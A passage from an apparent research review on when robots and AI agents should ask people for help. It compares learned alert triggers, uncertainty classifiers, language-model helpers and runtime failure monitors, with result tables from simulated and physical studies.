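The reward for an alert follows the rule less closely. If help arrives and the explored area grows, the alert earns between 6 and 11 points, while ordinary progress earns 1. An unnecessary alert can also earn the higher reward, because the area after help is compared with the area before it, not with what the robot would have explored alone. A useful alert also carries no penalty for the operator's time. Jiang and colleagues separately checked the effect of help by replaying 40 simulated states with and without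 it. On average, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

In the physical study, 20 people supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, outdoors. Each did three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule and one with learned alerts. The fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Throughout, participants also had to check the labels the robot gave objects.

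| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery (seconds) | none | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Reported workload (NASA-TLX questionnaire) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 14% more area than with the fixed rule and interrupted the operator 37% less often. The differences in area explored, number of alerts, success rate and workload were statistically significant, but those in recovery time and trust were not. More than a third of the learned alerts still did not lead to both help and progress.

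Workload was highest without alerts, because participants had to keep watching the robot while they checked labels. They reported that alerts were most useful when they were focused on the labels. How much effort a question adds or saves therefore depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. A well-timed alert can save effort for someone who has to supervise the robot anyway.

The fixed rule was a weak baseline. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues also tested LinUCB, a simpler learning method that considers only the immediate reward. With expert helpers, the robot explored 232 square metres with their policy, 224 with LinUCB and 199 with the fixed rule. The physical study did not test LinUCB or any trigger based on model uncertainty. The simulated helpers replied at once, whereas real operators may delay or ignore an alert. Most participants were novices.

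*UniIntervene* (2026) also bases its trigger on values, but the robot first tries to recover without a person. When its value estimates show that progress has stalled, the robot retrieves a promising target from past human interventions and moves towards it. Training on real robots then needed fewer human interventions. *UniIntervene* concludes that the main problem in such training is slow, unproductive exploration, not catastrophic failure. In that case, D is small at each step, but the losses add up while the robot stays stuck.

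### Early and needless requests

A help trigger can also be trained on uncertainty about actions. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) studied a robot model that takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements as a series of tokens. They recorded four measures of the model's certainty for each token, then trained a small classifier to predict from the whole series of measurements whether the robot needed help. They trained one version on labels for every step and another only on whether each attempt succeeded, and compared them with a conformal threshold on entropy.

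| Trigger | First request in failed attempts (step) | Requests per failed attempt | Requests per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, every step labelled | 5.6 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| Classifier, only outcomes labelled | 7.9 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| Entropy threshold | 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.46 |

The classifier trained with labels for every step requested help earliest but also interrupted the most attempts that would have succeeded. If 90 of 100 attempts succeed, the first classifier makes about 64 needless requests and the second about 11. The first is better where failures are serious, and the second where the person is busy.

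When test conditions matched those in training, the first classifier agreed with the step labels 89% of the time, compared with 48% for the entropy threshold. The order and timing of the uncertainty measures therefore contain information that a single score leaves out. However, the step labels are partly subjective, because an annotator judged whether each action advanced the task.

### A language model as the helper

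Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (April 2026) replaced the person with a language model in *When to ASK*. Their system, ASK, measures uncertainty about actions by running the agent's policy network 100 times with dropout and adding the aleatoric and epistemic terms. This sum is the total entropy, so separating the two terms has no effect on when the agent asks. If the total exceeds a threshold, the language model receives a description of the agent's surroundings and the policy's suggested action, then chooses what to do.

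The tests of ASK used FrozenLake, where an agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the averages below are success rates. The policy had trained on 8-by-8 grids.

| Helper (billions of parameters) | 8 by 8, new layouts | 7 by 7 | 4 by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
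| 32 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 72 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

On grids of the familiar size, no helper improved the result, and the 3-billion-parameter model made it worse. On the two smaller sizes shown, the policy never reached the goal alone but often did with either of the two largest helpers. Because the agent consulted its helper at every step in those smaller-grid tests, they show that a good helper can rescue a failing policy but don't test whether the uncertainty score picks the right moments to ask.

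Asking for help was useless when the helper gave bad advice. On the 7 by 7 grids, the 7-billion-parameter model overrode the policy about half the time, and the agent never reached the goal. An automatic search set the thresholds for same-size grids, and it chose high ones for models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which suppressed their bad advice. The cost rule also raises the threshold when the helper is less reliable. The helpers were Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so newer models may become useful at a different size.

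### Choosing what to ask for

A robot can ask a person for a few words of help or ask them to take over its arm, which takes far more effort. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes that researchers have made more progress on calibrating whether a system should act, ask or abstain than on working out what form an intervention should take.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, choose between a question and a takeover. A policy proposes several action sequences, a world model predicts the images that would follow, and a vision-language model describes each outcome in words. The vision-language model then judges which outcome fits the user's instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction turns its probabilities into a set of plausible answers:

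- If the set contains one outcome, the robot carries out that sequence.
- If it contains several, the robot asks a question, such as whether the user wanted the block on the left or the right.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to demonstrate a correction, which it then uses to improve the policy.

In ambiguous situations, the method improved results by 30% over earlier uncalibrated methods. The agent asks for help when it is uncertain which action satisfies the instruction. The transition model predicts the outcomes, but its uncertainty about them does not trigger a request. If the transition model wrongly predicts that a block will stay put on a slippery floor, the vision-language model may confidently choose an action that fails.

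### Transition models and real people

No published study seems to have directly tested an agent that uses the spread of its transition model's predictions to decide when to interrupt a person. Such a test would compare sessions that differ only in what triggers the request for help. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) measures disagreement about the next latent state and predicts when an operator would take over, but it uses both as penalties while training a robot hand, not to decide when to ask for help.

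*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test. Its transition model samples 200 possible 10-step futures for a robot arm. The robot calls a person if these futures are on average too far from the human demonstrations, or if a classifier repeatedly predicts failure. The spread among the futures is not itself a trigger. The classifier learns from the moments just before a person intervened, so the robot doesn't have to fail to collect examples.

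On two physical tasks, packing coffee pods and assembling gears, the robot and person together succeeded 93% and 83% of the time in the third round. With ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method, they succeeded 58% and 70% of the time. The number of interventions was kept the same for both methods.

They also compared the triggers with the judgement of a person who watched the robot throughout. The table shows the number of steps that both the person and the trigger flagged, divided by the number that at least one of them flagged. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

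| Task | Liu and colleagues | ThriftyDAgger | PATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Threading (simulated) | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Coffee pod packing | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gear assembly | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

ThriftyDAgger combines disagreement about actions with a learned value that estimates risk. PATO comes closest to asking for help based on the spread of predicted transitions, because it combines disagreement about actions with the variance of predicted future latent states. It agreed poorly with the person, but we can't tell from the table which of its two parts was responsible. Liu and colleagues attribute many of both methods' false alarms to moments such as grasping and releasing, where the demonstrations contained several acceptable actions.

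The paper's own trigger had an advantage because it learned from human interventions, the same kind of judgement that the test used as its standard. Only one person took part per task, so the classifier may also have learned that person's habits.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, extended this approach to several tasks at once, and robots and people together averaged more than 95% success. Their system, Sirius-Fleet, reduces the person's workload as the robots improve. It tracks how often people intervene in each task and relaxes the threshold for flagging unfamiliar states in tasks where they intervene less. However, a tired or distracted operator also intervenes less, so the robot could start asking for less help when it still needs it.
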